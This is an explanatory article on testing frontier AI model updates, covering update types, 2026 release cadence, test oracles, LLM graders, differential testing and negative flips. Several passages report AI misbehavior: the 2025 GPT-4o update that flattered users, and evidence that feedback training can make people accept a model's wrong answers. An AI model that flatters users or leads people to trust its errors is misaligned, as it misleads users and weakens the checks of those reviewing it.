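# Change impact analysis for frontier AI model updates, using methods from software testing

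## How frontier models are updated and what change impact analysis asks

Change impact analysis identifies what a proposed change to a system could affect, so that people can decide what to test and review before the change goes live. Software engineers have practiced it for decades. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now pose much the same problem. Their developers replace or adjust them every few weeks, and an adjustment meant to improve one behavior can unintentionally alter others.

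### What an update can consist of

A language model takes in text and produces text based on its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Many updates change these weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company retrains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of data and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. One signal may measure whether answers are correct, and another whether users like them.

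An update can bring in fresher data, add a reward signal or change the balance among existing reward signals. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single model. Even when each adjustment does well alone, their combined effect is still unknown.

Other updates need no training. A company can instead change the system prompt, the text it places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used a new system prompt on January 22, 2026 to give GPT-5.2 Instant, then the quick-answering version of its model, a more conversational default personality.

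Companies also adjust how long a model reasons before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower version, because it had found that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored on February 4. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended to get more reasoning got less than before, though the model's name hadn't changed. OpenAI's *Changelog* for outside developers also lists a new default of medium reasoning effort among the changes in GPT-5.5. A developer who had never touched that setting got a new model and possibly a different amount of reasoning on the same day, and would have had trouble telling which of the two had changed an answer.

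An update can also change the serving software, the code that runs the weights on chips and feeds them input. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for developers without changing the weights. Such an update isn't supposed to change the model's answers either, but serving code can have bugs. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. It advised developers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, according to its *Changelog*.

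Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips, and each family needs its own serving software, so Anthropic has more of this software to keep consistent than most AI companies do. The software developer Simon Willison points out that some bugs Anthropic described in 2025 affected only the copies of Claude running on Google's TPU chips. Two people could have asked the same version of Claude the same question and gotten answers of different quality, depending on which machine processed it.

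People who use a chat product interact with a whole system, and the model's weights are one part of it. In October 2025, ChatGPT had a router that sent messages showing acute distress to a different model from the one handling the rest of the conversation. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, runs behind safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request before or during a response. Anthropic also investigated a run of complaints about its coding tool Claude Code in spring 2026 and found no fault in the underlying model service. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to a changed reasoning default, a caching bug and a new line in the system prompt, all of which a tester comparing only the weights would have missed.

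### How often new versions arrived in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show thirteen dates between February 5 and November 9, 2026 on which it introduced at least one new model, or about one every three weeks. That count includes both large and small models, and one of the thirteen, Claude Mythos Preview, was open only to invited organizations. The interval between a version and its direct successor is more useful for change impact analysis, because those are the two versions somebody has to compare. The table gives this interval for five product lines. Google's dates come from its update log for developers. The November date for OpenAI comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's notices.

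| Company | Product line | Versions and 2026 release dates | Days between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus | 4.6 (Feb 5), 4.7 (Apr 16), 4.8 (May 28), 5 (Jul 24), 5.5 (Sep 22) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable | 5 (Jun 9), 5.1 (Sep 1), 5.2 (Nov 9) | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI | Most capable GPT model for developers | 5.4 (Mar 5), 5.5 (Apr 24), 5.6 Sol (Jul 9), 6 Astra (Sep 3), 6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | 50, 76, 56, 75 |
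| OpenAI | GPT Sol | 5.6 (Jul 9), 6 (Sep 22), 6.1 (Sep 29), 6.2 (Nov 17) | 75, 7, 49 |
| Google | Gemini Flash | 3.5 (May 19), 3.6 (Jul 21), 3.7 (Aug 13), 3.8 (Sep 2) | 63, 23, 20 |

Developers typically update their largest models every six to twelve weeks. They can replace cheaper models much sooner. GPT-6 Sol had a successor after a week, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21, replaced it with 3.7 on August 13, and replaced 3.7 with 3.8 on September 2. A month-long review of some of these models would have finished after they had been replaced.

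Version numbers also omit many changes. Between January 10 and February 10, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 on five separate dates without renaming it. It adjusted thinking times on three of them, and on one of those three it also sped up the serving software. It replaced the personality prompt on another date, and on the last it updated the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses. Some later updates reached only some users. Releasebot records that on October 29, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new behavior only from the substitute model used after they reach their message limit.

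Sometimes a company changes the model behind a name but keeps the name. OpenAI gives developers the name "chat-latest" for a recent ChatGPT model, and it changed which model that was in May, June, August and October. It recommends other models for finished products, so developers who use the name have at least been warned. Google went further on October 8, when it began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so business software that requested the older model got the newer one with no change to its code.

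Even a customer who stays with a fixed version eventually has to replace it. On September 30, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which left two months to test a replacement. Part of that testing is easy because some changes cause immediate errors. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 returns an error message for several request formats that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted. A change in how the model answers a question about medication is harder to detect because it produces no error message.

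### Change impact analysis in ordinary software

The usual definition comes from Shawn Bohner and Robert Arnold's 1996 collection *Software Change Impact Analysis*. They defined change impact analysis as identifying the potential consequences of a change, or estimating what else engineers must modify to make it. They described two methods. Dependency analysis follows the links inside the code, such as function calls and the variables passed between functions. Traceability analysis follows the links between documents, from a requirement to the design that meets it, the code that implements the design and the tests that check the code.

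Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes the function that calculates sales tax. The programmer searches the code for every place that calls the function and finds three: the checkout page, the refund form and the monthly accounts. The programmer then repeats the tests that run those parts. If the totals in the accounts change, an accountant should check them before anyone files a return. The programmer has answered three questions: what could the change affect, which tests would show the effects, and who must look at the results? The same questions apply to an update of a language model, but they are harder to answer.

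The effects of model updates are harder to trace than those of code changes because a trained network can't be divided into parts with known dependents. In ordinary software, a function that calculates tax sits in one place, and a tool can list everything that depends on it. No such list exists for a network, which stores what it has learned across shared weights. The weights that help it conjugate French verbs also help it give advice about a fever, so training meant to change one can affect the other. OpenAI described a similar problem in its retrospective on the 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew because the model flattered users. Its early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the flattery. Updates outside the weights are easier to trace. An engineer can establish exactly which requests will include a new system prompt, but still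 has to run the model to find out how the prompt changes its responses.

### A small invented update

Suppose a company's assistant, which answers questions from the public, tends to guess when a request is vague, so staff retrain it on 2,000 examples in which it asks a clarifying question instead. The version now in use is the baseline model, and the retrained version, which the company has not yet accepted or rejected, is the candidate model.

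The company keeps a test suite, a fixed collection of 400 inputs, each with a condition that the output must meet. An evaluation measures how a model behaves. It needs inputs, a way to score the outputs and a rule for turning the scores into a result. That rule matters more than in ordinary software, because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. For its o3-pro model in 2025, OpenAI reported a measure that counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts, which gave a lower score than a looser rule would have.

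OpenAI said in 2025 that before a release, it scores the candidate model on datasets covering areas such as math, coding and personality, and runs safety evaluations that can block a launch. It also evaluates the model without a fixed test suite, by having experienced staff talk with it and a small share of users try it in a live comparison with the current version.

At the invented company, the baseline passes 340 of the 400 tests and the candidate passes 348. The candidate passes 20 tests that the baseline fails, but fails 12 that the baseline passes. The net gain of 8 may be an improvement overall, but it doesn't show the 12 new failures.

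A behavioral difference is a change, whether good, bad or neutral, in how the two versions tend to respond to the same input. When asked to book a table for Friday, for example, the baseline picks seven o'clock, while the candidate asks what time would suit, as the staff wanted. When asked for a novel to read on a long flight, the two usually recommend different books, but this difference doesn't matter. The definition includes "tend" because the baseline might also name two different books if asked twice, so a single pair of answers proves little.

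A user then writes that a toddler has just drunk bleach. The baseline model's reply is to call poison control immediately. In most runs, the candidate's reply begins with a question about how much the child drank. None of the 2,000 training examples mentioned an emergency. They trained the model to reply with questions when a message leaves out information, and people in an emergency write short messages that leave out a lot.

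This update could affect any brief or incomplete request, which covers far more than restaurant bookings. Tests that include emergencies would show the damage, but a suite that the staff wrote with vague bookings in mind may not have any. A clinician should review the poisoning answers, while the novels can go through unread.

A regression is a behavioral difference that makes the candidate worse than the baseline by some stated standard. The bleach answer is a regression under any standard the company would be willing to publish, but other cases are less clear. Suppose a user asks for 30 degrees in Fahrenheit, and the baseline responds with 86 while the candidate responds with a question about which scale the 30 is on. This change is a regression if the standard rewards quick answers whenever one reading is far more likely than the rest, but an improvement if the standard penalizes unstated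 assumptions. The company can't determine which standard it should hold from the two outputs alone.

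## The oracle problem: judging whether a changed answer is worse

To call a changed answer a regression, a tester needs a way to tell whether it is worse than the old one. Software testers call this a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behavior from its incorrect behavior. An answer key can serve as a test oracle, and so can an accountant who checks the totals. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Even when a computer can generate a million test inputs overnight, testers still need a way to determine the right outputs.

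William Howden introduced the term "oracle" in 1978. Four years later, Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-testable Programs" described programs that have no oracle, or none that a tester could practically use. One example is a program that people write to find an answer they don't have. Many questions to a language model pose the same problem. Someone who asks whether two drugs interact usually can't check the reply, and the company testing the model can't look up the correct answer to every question its users might ask.

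Barr and colleagues treat an oracle as a function D that takes a test and returns true (accept) or false (reject), though it may give no verdict on some tests. They compare it with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, or D(a) ⇒ G(a), so an unsound oracle lets wrong answers through. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, or G(a) ⇒ D(a), so an incomplete oracle rejects right answers. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors misses and false alarms. Since real oracles make both, Kaner prefers to call an oracle a tool that helps a tester decide whether the program passed.

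### Four kinds of oracle

A specified oracle checks behavior against a written statement of what the system should do. In ordinary software, the statement can be an equation. If a program stores items in a stack, then adding an item and removing the top one must give back the original stack, and a tool can check that automatically. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a behavior specification, such as the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should respond. These documents are in ordinary prose, so someone has to decide how a rule applies to each answer. Suppose the company with the clarifying-question assistant writes that the assistant should ask when a request is unclear but never delay urgent help. That rule settles the case of the toddler who drank bleach, but not a message that says only "my chest feels odd," which is unclear and may be urgent.

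A derived oracle defines correct behavior from another source, such as the documentation, a program that another team wrote for the same job, or the previous version of the system. For a model update, the obvious choice is the baseline model. Metamorphic relations are also derived oracles, but only partial ones, because they can show that two answers are inconsistent without showing which is wrong.

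An implicit oracle relies on signs of failure that can be recognized without knowing the subject. A crash, for example, is nearly always a fault. A language model can return an empty reply, stop mid-sentence or produce a data file that other software can't read. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) counted missing replies. Kaplan showed Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that reasons before answering, 100 exchanges in which it appeared to have given harmful medical advice. On 46 of the 240 medical questions that followed, the model reached its output limit before answering. After 100 exchanges of correct advice, it answered all 240. Counting missing replies takes no medical judgment, but it doesn't show whether the advice got worse. Kaplan's grader found nothing harmful in the 194 answers the model finished.

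When no automatic check will do, a person has to judge, as the clinician does with the poisoning answers. Barr and colleagues mainly discuss the cost of human oracles, because people read slowly and a company can pay for only so much review. People also make mistakes. In one experiment the survey describes, people checked rules that a tool called Daikon had inferred from runs of Java programs, and they misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

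### Why the previous version is a weak oracle

Regression testing checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Barr and colleagues point out that it relies on the assumption that the previous version was right about existing functions. How safe that assumption is depends on the purpose of the change. Dᵢ denotes the oracle for version i. If programmers only repair a fault, the standard stays the same, so Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ. If they add a feature, they extend the old oracle with a new part, ΔD, that covers the new behavior. But if the requirements have changed, the old and new oracles conflict on some inputs, and the tester must use ΔD wherever it applies and Dᵢ everywhere else.

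Retraining an assistant to ask clarifying questions is a change of requirements, so someone has to know which inputs ΔD covers. It covers the restaurant booking and not the bleach message, but nobody has decided whether it covers the Fahrenheit conversion. A software team could look for the boundary in its requirements document, but the company has only 2,000 examples, all from one side of the boundary.

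If the company's 400 tests had no pass conditions and the baseline were the only oracle, the candidate's 12 new failures and 20 new passes would appear as 32 changed answers, and the tester couldn't tell the failures from the passes. Some of the 40 tests that both versions failed might not be flagged, because two models can give the same wrong answer. Many of the 328 tests that both versions passed would be flagged because the wording changed.

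### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A well-known dispute about a model update centered on what its tests could measure. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 percent to 86.8 percent. Fortune (2023) mistakenly reported that these results came from asking repeatedly about 17077, which was only one of the 500 numbers.

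The answer key was correct, since all 500 numbers were prime, but a model that always said "prime" without checking would have scored 100 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite." GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. The models often listed the possible factors and then answered without dividing by any of them.

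The mix of primes and composites in a test set can change how two models compare. Suppose one model calls 97.6 percent of numbers prime, whether or not they are, and another calls only 2.4 percent prime. The first gets 97.6 percent of primes and 2.4 percent of composites right, and the second does the reverse, so both score 50 percent on an even mix. On primes alone, the second model looks about 95 points worse.

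Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 percent to 51 percent. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two tests used different composites. The new test included numbers such as 16450 and 9175, which can be recognized as composite from their last digit, and the March version got those right. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The March version could apparently identify easy composites but not hard ones, and the June version did about as well as giving the same answer every time would on an even mix of primes and composites.

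A plausible cause of the drop is that in June GPT-4 often skipped the steps when the prompt told it to think step by step. The researchers saw the same thing when they asked how many "happy" numbers were in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in March to 35.2 percent in June, and its average reply shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June.

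Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with some suitable prompt) from its behavior (what it does with a particular prompt). The tests showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed greatly, but not whether it had lost any capability. For a developer whose product depended on the old prompt, the change was a regression either way.

In the coding test, the researchers told GPT-4 to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically checks solutions, and to output only code. In June, GPT-4 began putting three backticks before and after its code. Chat programs use these marks to format code, but LeetCode rejected them as invalid. Critics recounted the results after removing the marks, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, reproduces their figures.

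| GPT-4 test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes only | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| Primes and composites | 84% correct | 51% correct |
| Code exactly as GPT-4 sent it | 26 of 50 accepted | 5 of 50 accepted |
| Code without the extra marks | 26 of 50 accepted | 35 of 50 accepted |

GPT-4 solved 21 fewer problems by one standard and 9 more by the other. Both counts are useful because the June version wrote better programs but disobeyed the instruction to send only code, which could break any software that ran its replies directly. A person reading the answer in a chat window would have been better off with the June version.

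Some of the changes couldn't be checked against an answer key. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-4 gave an opinion 97.6 percent of the time in March but only 22.1 percent in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27 percent of its opinions changed. When the same version was asked twice, only 2.8 percent of its opinions changed in March and 7.0 percent in June, so the update had a real effect. The comparison can't show which opinions were right, or whether a model should offer any. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

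### Graders and false alarms

A company that wants to judge 100,000 answers will probably use a grader, a language model instructed to judge another model's outputs. A grader is an oracle that misses some real cases and raises some false alarms. When the behavior in question is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that they outnumber the real cases.

Suppose 0.1 percent of the baseline's 100,000 answers, or 100 answers, contain dangerous medical advice. The grader catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so it flags 90 dangerous answers and 999 harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. Catching all 100 dangerous answers would raise that share to just 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, while still catching 90 dangerous answers, would raise it to 47 percent.

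Suppose the candidate gives the same amount of dangerous advice as the baseline, but its style causes the grader to make mistakes slightly more often, wrongly flagging 1.5 percent of the harmless answers.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous answers flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 999 | 1,499 |
| Total flags | 1,089 | 1,589 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8.3% | 5.7% |

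The grader flags about 500 more answers, a rise of 46 percent, though the candidate is no more dangerous. The same kind of error can also hide a regression. If the candidate gave 200 dangerous answers, twice as many as the previous model, but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.9 percent, the number of flags would fall to about 1,078.

### Do a grader's errors cancel out?

Kaplan argues that comparing two versions largely avoids the problem of an imperfect grader, because errors the grader makes equally on both versions cancel. Algebra shows how far this is true. Let θ be the true rate of the behavior, s the share of real cases the grader catches, and f the share of other answers it wrongly flags. The grader flags a fraction sθ + f(1 − θ) of all answers. If s and f are the same for both versions, the flag rates differ by (s − f) times the true difference. On average, the grader will therefore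 show no difference where none exists, and it will make a real difference look smaller without reversing its direction, as long as s is larger than f.

Kaplan's grader for medical advice, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was tested on answers to 200 questions for which Kaplan already knew the correct labels. It accepted every correct answer but flagged 77 percent of the harmful ones. If those rates held for both versions of the model, a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful advice would appear as a rise of 7.7 points.

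The argument depends on s and f staying constant from one model to another, and Kaplan's main check can't establish that. Kaplan sampled each model twice and confirmed that the two samples differed only by chance, which shows how much random variation to expect. But the grader's error rates are bound to be the same for two samples of one model, even if they differ between models.

A model update can easily change a grader's error rates. For example, a grader instructed to flag unhelpful answers may start flagging the clarifying questions that the company deliberately trained its assistant to ask. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calls this version-dependent judge error. The grader stays fixed, but each release changes the outputs it has to assess. Similarly, a diagnostic test's error rates in one group of patients may not hold in another.

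### Correcting for the errors

People can estimate s and f by labeling a sample of answers and comparing their labels with the grader's, then use these estimates to correct the count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978. The estimated true rate is (flagged rate − f) / (s − f). For the baseline, this gives the correct rate, (1.089% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.1%.

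Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and treated human votes as the truth. The uncorrected grader misestimated how often each of six models won, and the correction brought each model's average error close to zero. But the 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges meant to contain the true win rate 95 percent of the time, were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals like those would be too wide to detect the invented company's change, since its candidate improved by only 2 points on its test suite.

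Human labels can also be more useful without the grader. Lee and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of labels gives a more precise estimate when used to calibrate a grader or when simply counted. On Chatbot Arena, counting was more precise than calibrating any of the seven graders they examined, though stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that calibrating it gave a more precise estimate than counting.

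The formula still works if the new model gives more or fewer bad answers than the model whose answers people labeled, but it fails if the grader's error rates have changed. In the example, correcting the candidate's flags with the baseline's error rates gives (1.589% − 1%) / 0.89, or about 0.66 percent. The company would conclude that dangerous advice had risen from 100 answers to roughly 660, when it hadn't risen. Based on the uncorrected flags, the increase would have been 46 percent, so the correction made the error much worse.

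Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one shared calibration for two models for this reason, since the comparison can favor the wrong model and look highly certain. Fiedler shows this happening with real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, and recommends reporting how much the grader's quality differs between the models.

It is safer to label answers from each version and calculate the grader's error rates for each one separately, but this takes many labels when the behavior is rare. People would need to label about 7,700 harmless answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 1 and 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. In this example, it would be less work to read all of the roughly 2,700 answers the grader flagged, which would show 90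 real cases in each version. This wouldn't show how many dangerous answers the grader missed, so people would also need to read some unflagged answers or give the grader known dangerous ones in each version's style.

An overall error rate can hide variation, since a grader may be reliable on short factual answers and poor on long medical ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore includes the grader's error rates in its estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. It also lists position bias, where a grader comparing two answers favors one because of where it appears, among graders' systematic errors. Testers can show each pair in both orders and remove anything that identifies which model version wrote each answer.

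Blinding also matters for the people who check the grader, since seeing its label may incline them to agree. Kaplan's reviewers labeled 60 replies without seeing the grader's labels, which matched theirs on 96 percent of the replies that took a clear position. That figure is less reassuring because one of the two reviewers was an AI assistant, and Kaplan, the only human, labeled just 20 of the replies. A grader can also be consistent without being accurate. When Kaplan had the grader score 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time, but it missed nearly a quarter of the harmful answers on medical advice.

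Human labels also contain errors. If people label 1 percent of harmless answers as dangerous, they have the same problem with rare behaviors as the grader in the example. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that treating such labels as the truth measures only how well the grader agrees with the labelers. Testers who know the human error rates can correct for them if the grader and the labelers err independently, but a fluent, confident wrong answer may well fool both. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also cites evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. An update trained on users' approval could therefore make the people checking it less reliable, and testers would need to measure their error rates again for the new version.

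## Differential testing: running two versions on the same inputs

Differential testing means giving the same input to two systems and examining the cases where their outputs differ. A company that can't judge every answer can use it to find the answers that changed and read only those. McKeeman wrote the classic account, *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after using the method at the computer maker DIGITAL to test C compilers, which translate C code into instructions for a processor.

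### How the method found bugs in compilers

McKeeman's team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared their output. If one compiler crashed, never finished or produced a different result, a person looked for a bug. Nobody had to work out by hand what a random program should print. The computers could run millions of tests, and people examined only the few in which the compilers behaved differently.

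The team spent most of its effort making those disagreements worth reading. Random characters test little more than whether a compiler rejects nonsense, so the team improved its test inputs through seven levels of quality, ending with programs that ran and printed enough output to compare. Another tool then shortened each failing program by deleting statements or simplifying numbers, keeping every change that preserved the failure. It typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations. If two models disagreed on a long conversation, a tester could shorten it in the same way, but would have to run both models several times after each cut because their answers vary.

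The method's best-known success is Csmith, a generator of random C programs that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled each program with several compilers and suspected a bug in any compiler whose result disagreed with the majority. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs the highest priority level, which blocks a release. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison, so that 1 evaluated as greater than 255.

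Yang and colleagues also compared versions of the same compiler. They ran a million random programs through ten versions of LLVM and measured how often each version silently produced code that gave wrong results. The rate rose from about 0.17 percent in version 2.2 to 7.5 percent in version 2.4, then fell to 0.0002 percent by version 2.8. McKeeman had suggested a similar comparison for companies replacing an old compiler. Because customers come to depend on the old behavior, the tester should check every result that differs from the old compiler's, even if the new result is correct. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that Google's engineers also run two versions of a program on the same input.

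### Do the premises hold for language models?

Yang and colleagues reason that if several compilers follow the same specification, and each always gives the same output for the same input, they must agree on every valid program. When two disagree, at least one is wrong. Finding most of the bugs this way also requires compilers independent enough not to make the same mistakes.

The C standard supplies the shared specification, but it leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined and 52 unspecified, and compilers may handle these differently without being wrong. Much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them. Most prompts to a language model also allow many different answers. For example, a request for a novel to read on a flight has thousands of acceptable ones. A tester can follow Csmith's example and use only prompts with one right answer, such as arithmetic problems, or can compare one feature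 of the replies, such as whether each includes advice to call poison control. A disagreement on that feature is meaningful, but this method finds only the kinds of difference that somebody thought to check.

Outputs aren't reliably repeatable either. A language model usually chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness it uses. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely one, but in practice its answers can still vary. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to write the same Python program 50 times at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an identical program every time, while Mistral Medium wrote 50 different ones. All 50 worked, so comparing their text would have shown a difference between every pair of runs, even though their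 test results were the same.

Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy. Different teams wrote the compilers, and Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suspect this is because most bugs were in the stage that works on a compiler's internal version of the code, which each team designs differently. Two versions of one language model have much more in common. The candidate often starts from the baseline's weights or learns from much of the same data, and the same company decides what counts as a good answer for both.

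### Faults that both versions share

N-version programming runs several separately written programs at once and takes a majority vote. Another proposal was to test two such programs against each other and assume that the output was correct wherever they agreed. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

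Twenty-seven students at two universities each independently wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a program they trusted. Six versions never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99 percent of the tests.

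If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given test is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all programs of pᵢ times the chance that the other 26 succeed. The chance that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. For the failure rates in the experiment, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives this as about 127 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

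Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37 of the same tests. Whether the points lie on a line is a yes-or-no question, so the programs gave the same answer whenever both were wrong. A tester comparing just these two programs could have noticed the fault in the 194 tests where only one failed, but not in the 37 where both did.

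Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models from several companies and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million further tests, while chance would predict about 115 such tests. Programs often failed together even when different companies' models had written them in different languages.

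The experiments suggest different causes for the joint failures. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier study and didn't think it caused the failures. Ron and colleagues traced many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. Two versions of a model could likewise both fail because an instruction is vague or a problem is hard.

Still, when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. But two versions of a model can't form a majority when they disagree, and an older version from the same company would be a poor third voter. A rival company's model would be more independent, though it could share some mistakes too, since models from different companies sometimes fail on the same inputs.

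Comparing two versions won't reveal an error they share, such as the same wrong dose for a medicine. This is tolerable when the aim is to find regressions, since a mistake the baseline already made isn't a regression. But finding no differences shows only that the candidate behaves like the baseline on the tested prompts, so if the baseline was unsafe on them, the candidate is too.

### Negative and positive flips

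When testers know the right answers, they can classify each change in output between two versions. A negative flip is an input that the baseline handles correctly and the candidate does not. A positive flip is the reverse. The terms come from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image recognition from Amazon. The paper compares two neural networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Each labeled 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, yet the two disagreed on 10.4 percent. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on 5.2 percent of the images without changing the score.

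Suppose a company tests two versions of a language model on 2,000 prompts, and accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent.

| | Candidate correct | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline correct | 1,500 | 100 (negative flips) | 1,600 |
| Baseline wrong | 180 (positive flips) | 220 | 400 |
| Total | 1,680 | 320 | 2,000 |

The gain of 80 correct answers is the 180 positive flips minus the 100 negative ones. The same two scores could have come from 80 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 400 positive and 320 negative. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the update just corrected some wrong answers or changed the answers to a third of the prompts.

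Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in different ways. Yan and colleagues divide by all the prompts, which gives 100/2,000, or 5 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the prompts the old version got right, which gives 100/1,600, or 6.25 percent. A user who relied on the old model's correct answers would care more about the second figure.

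Flips also show how much the two versions' mistakes overlap. If their errors were independent, the candidate would fail on 16 percent of the 1,600 prompts that the baseline got right, or 256, but it fails on only 100. Both versions are wrong on 220 prompts, whereas independent errors would give 64. Yan and colleagues found a similar overlap when they trained one network design twice. Negative flips were only 30 percent as common as they would have been with independent errors. Some images are probably hard for any network of that kind, much as some geometry was hard for the students.

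In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple (2024) argue that testers should also examine cases like the 220 prompts that both versions got wrong, because people learn to work around a familiar mistake and a new one can catch them out. One of their measures counts every prompt on which the new version is wrong and gives a different answer from the old one. They also trained new versions to imitate the old one at points where the new version would otherwise be wrong. This reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent, for example when replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2.

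Testers would save work if they could predict which answers will flip. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates to small open models. All six updates raised average accuracy. In five of them, the old version had solved between 43 and 125 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old one had solved.

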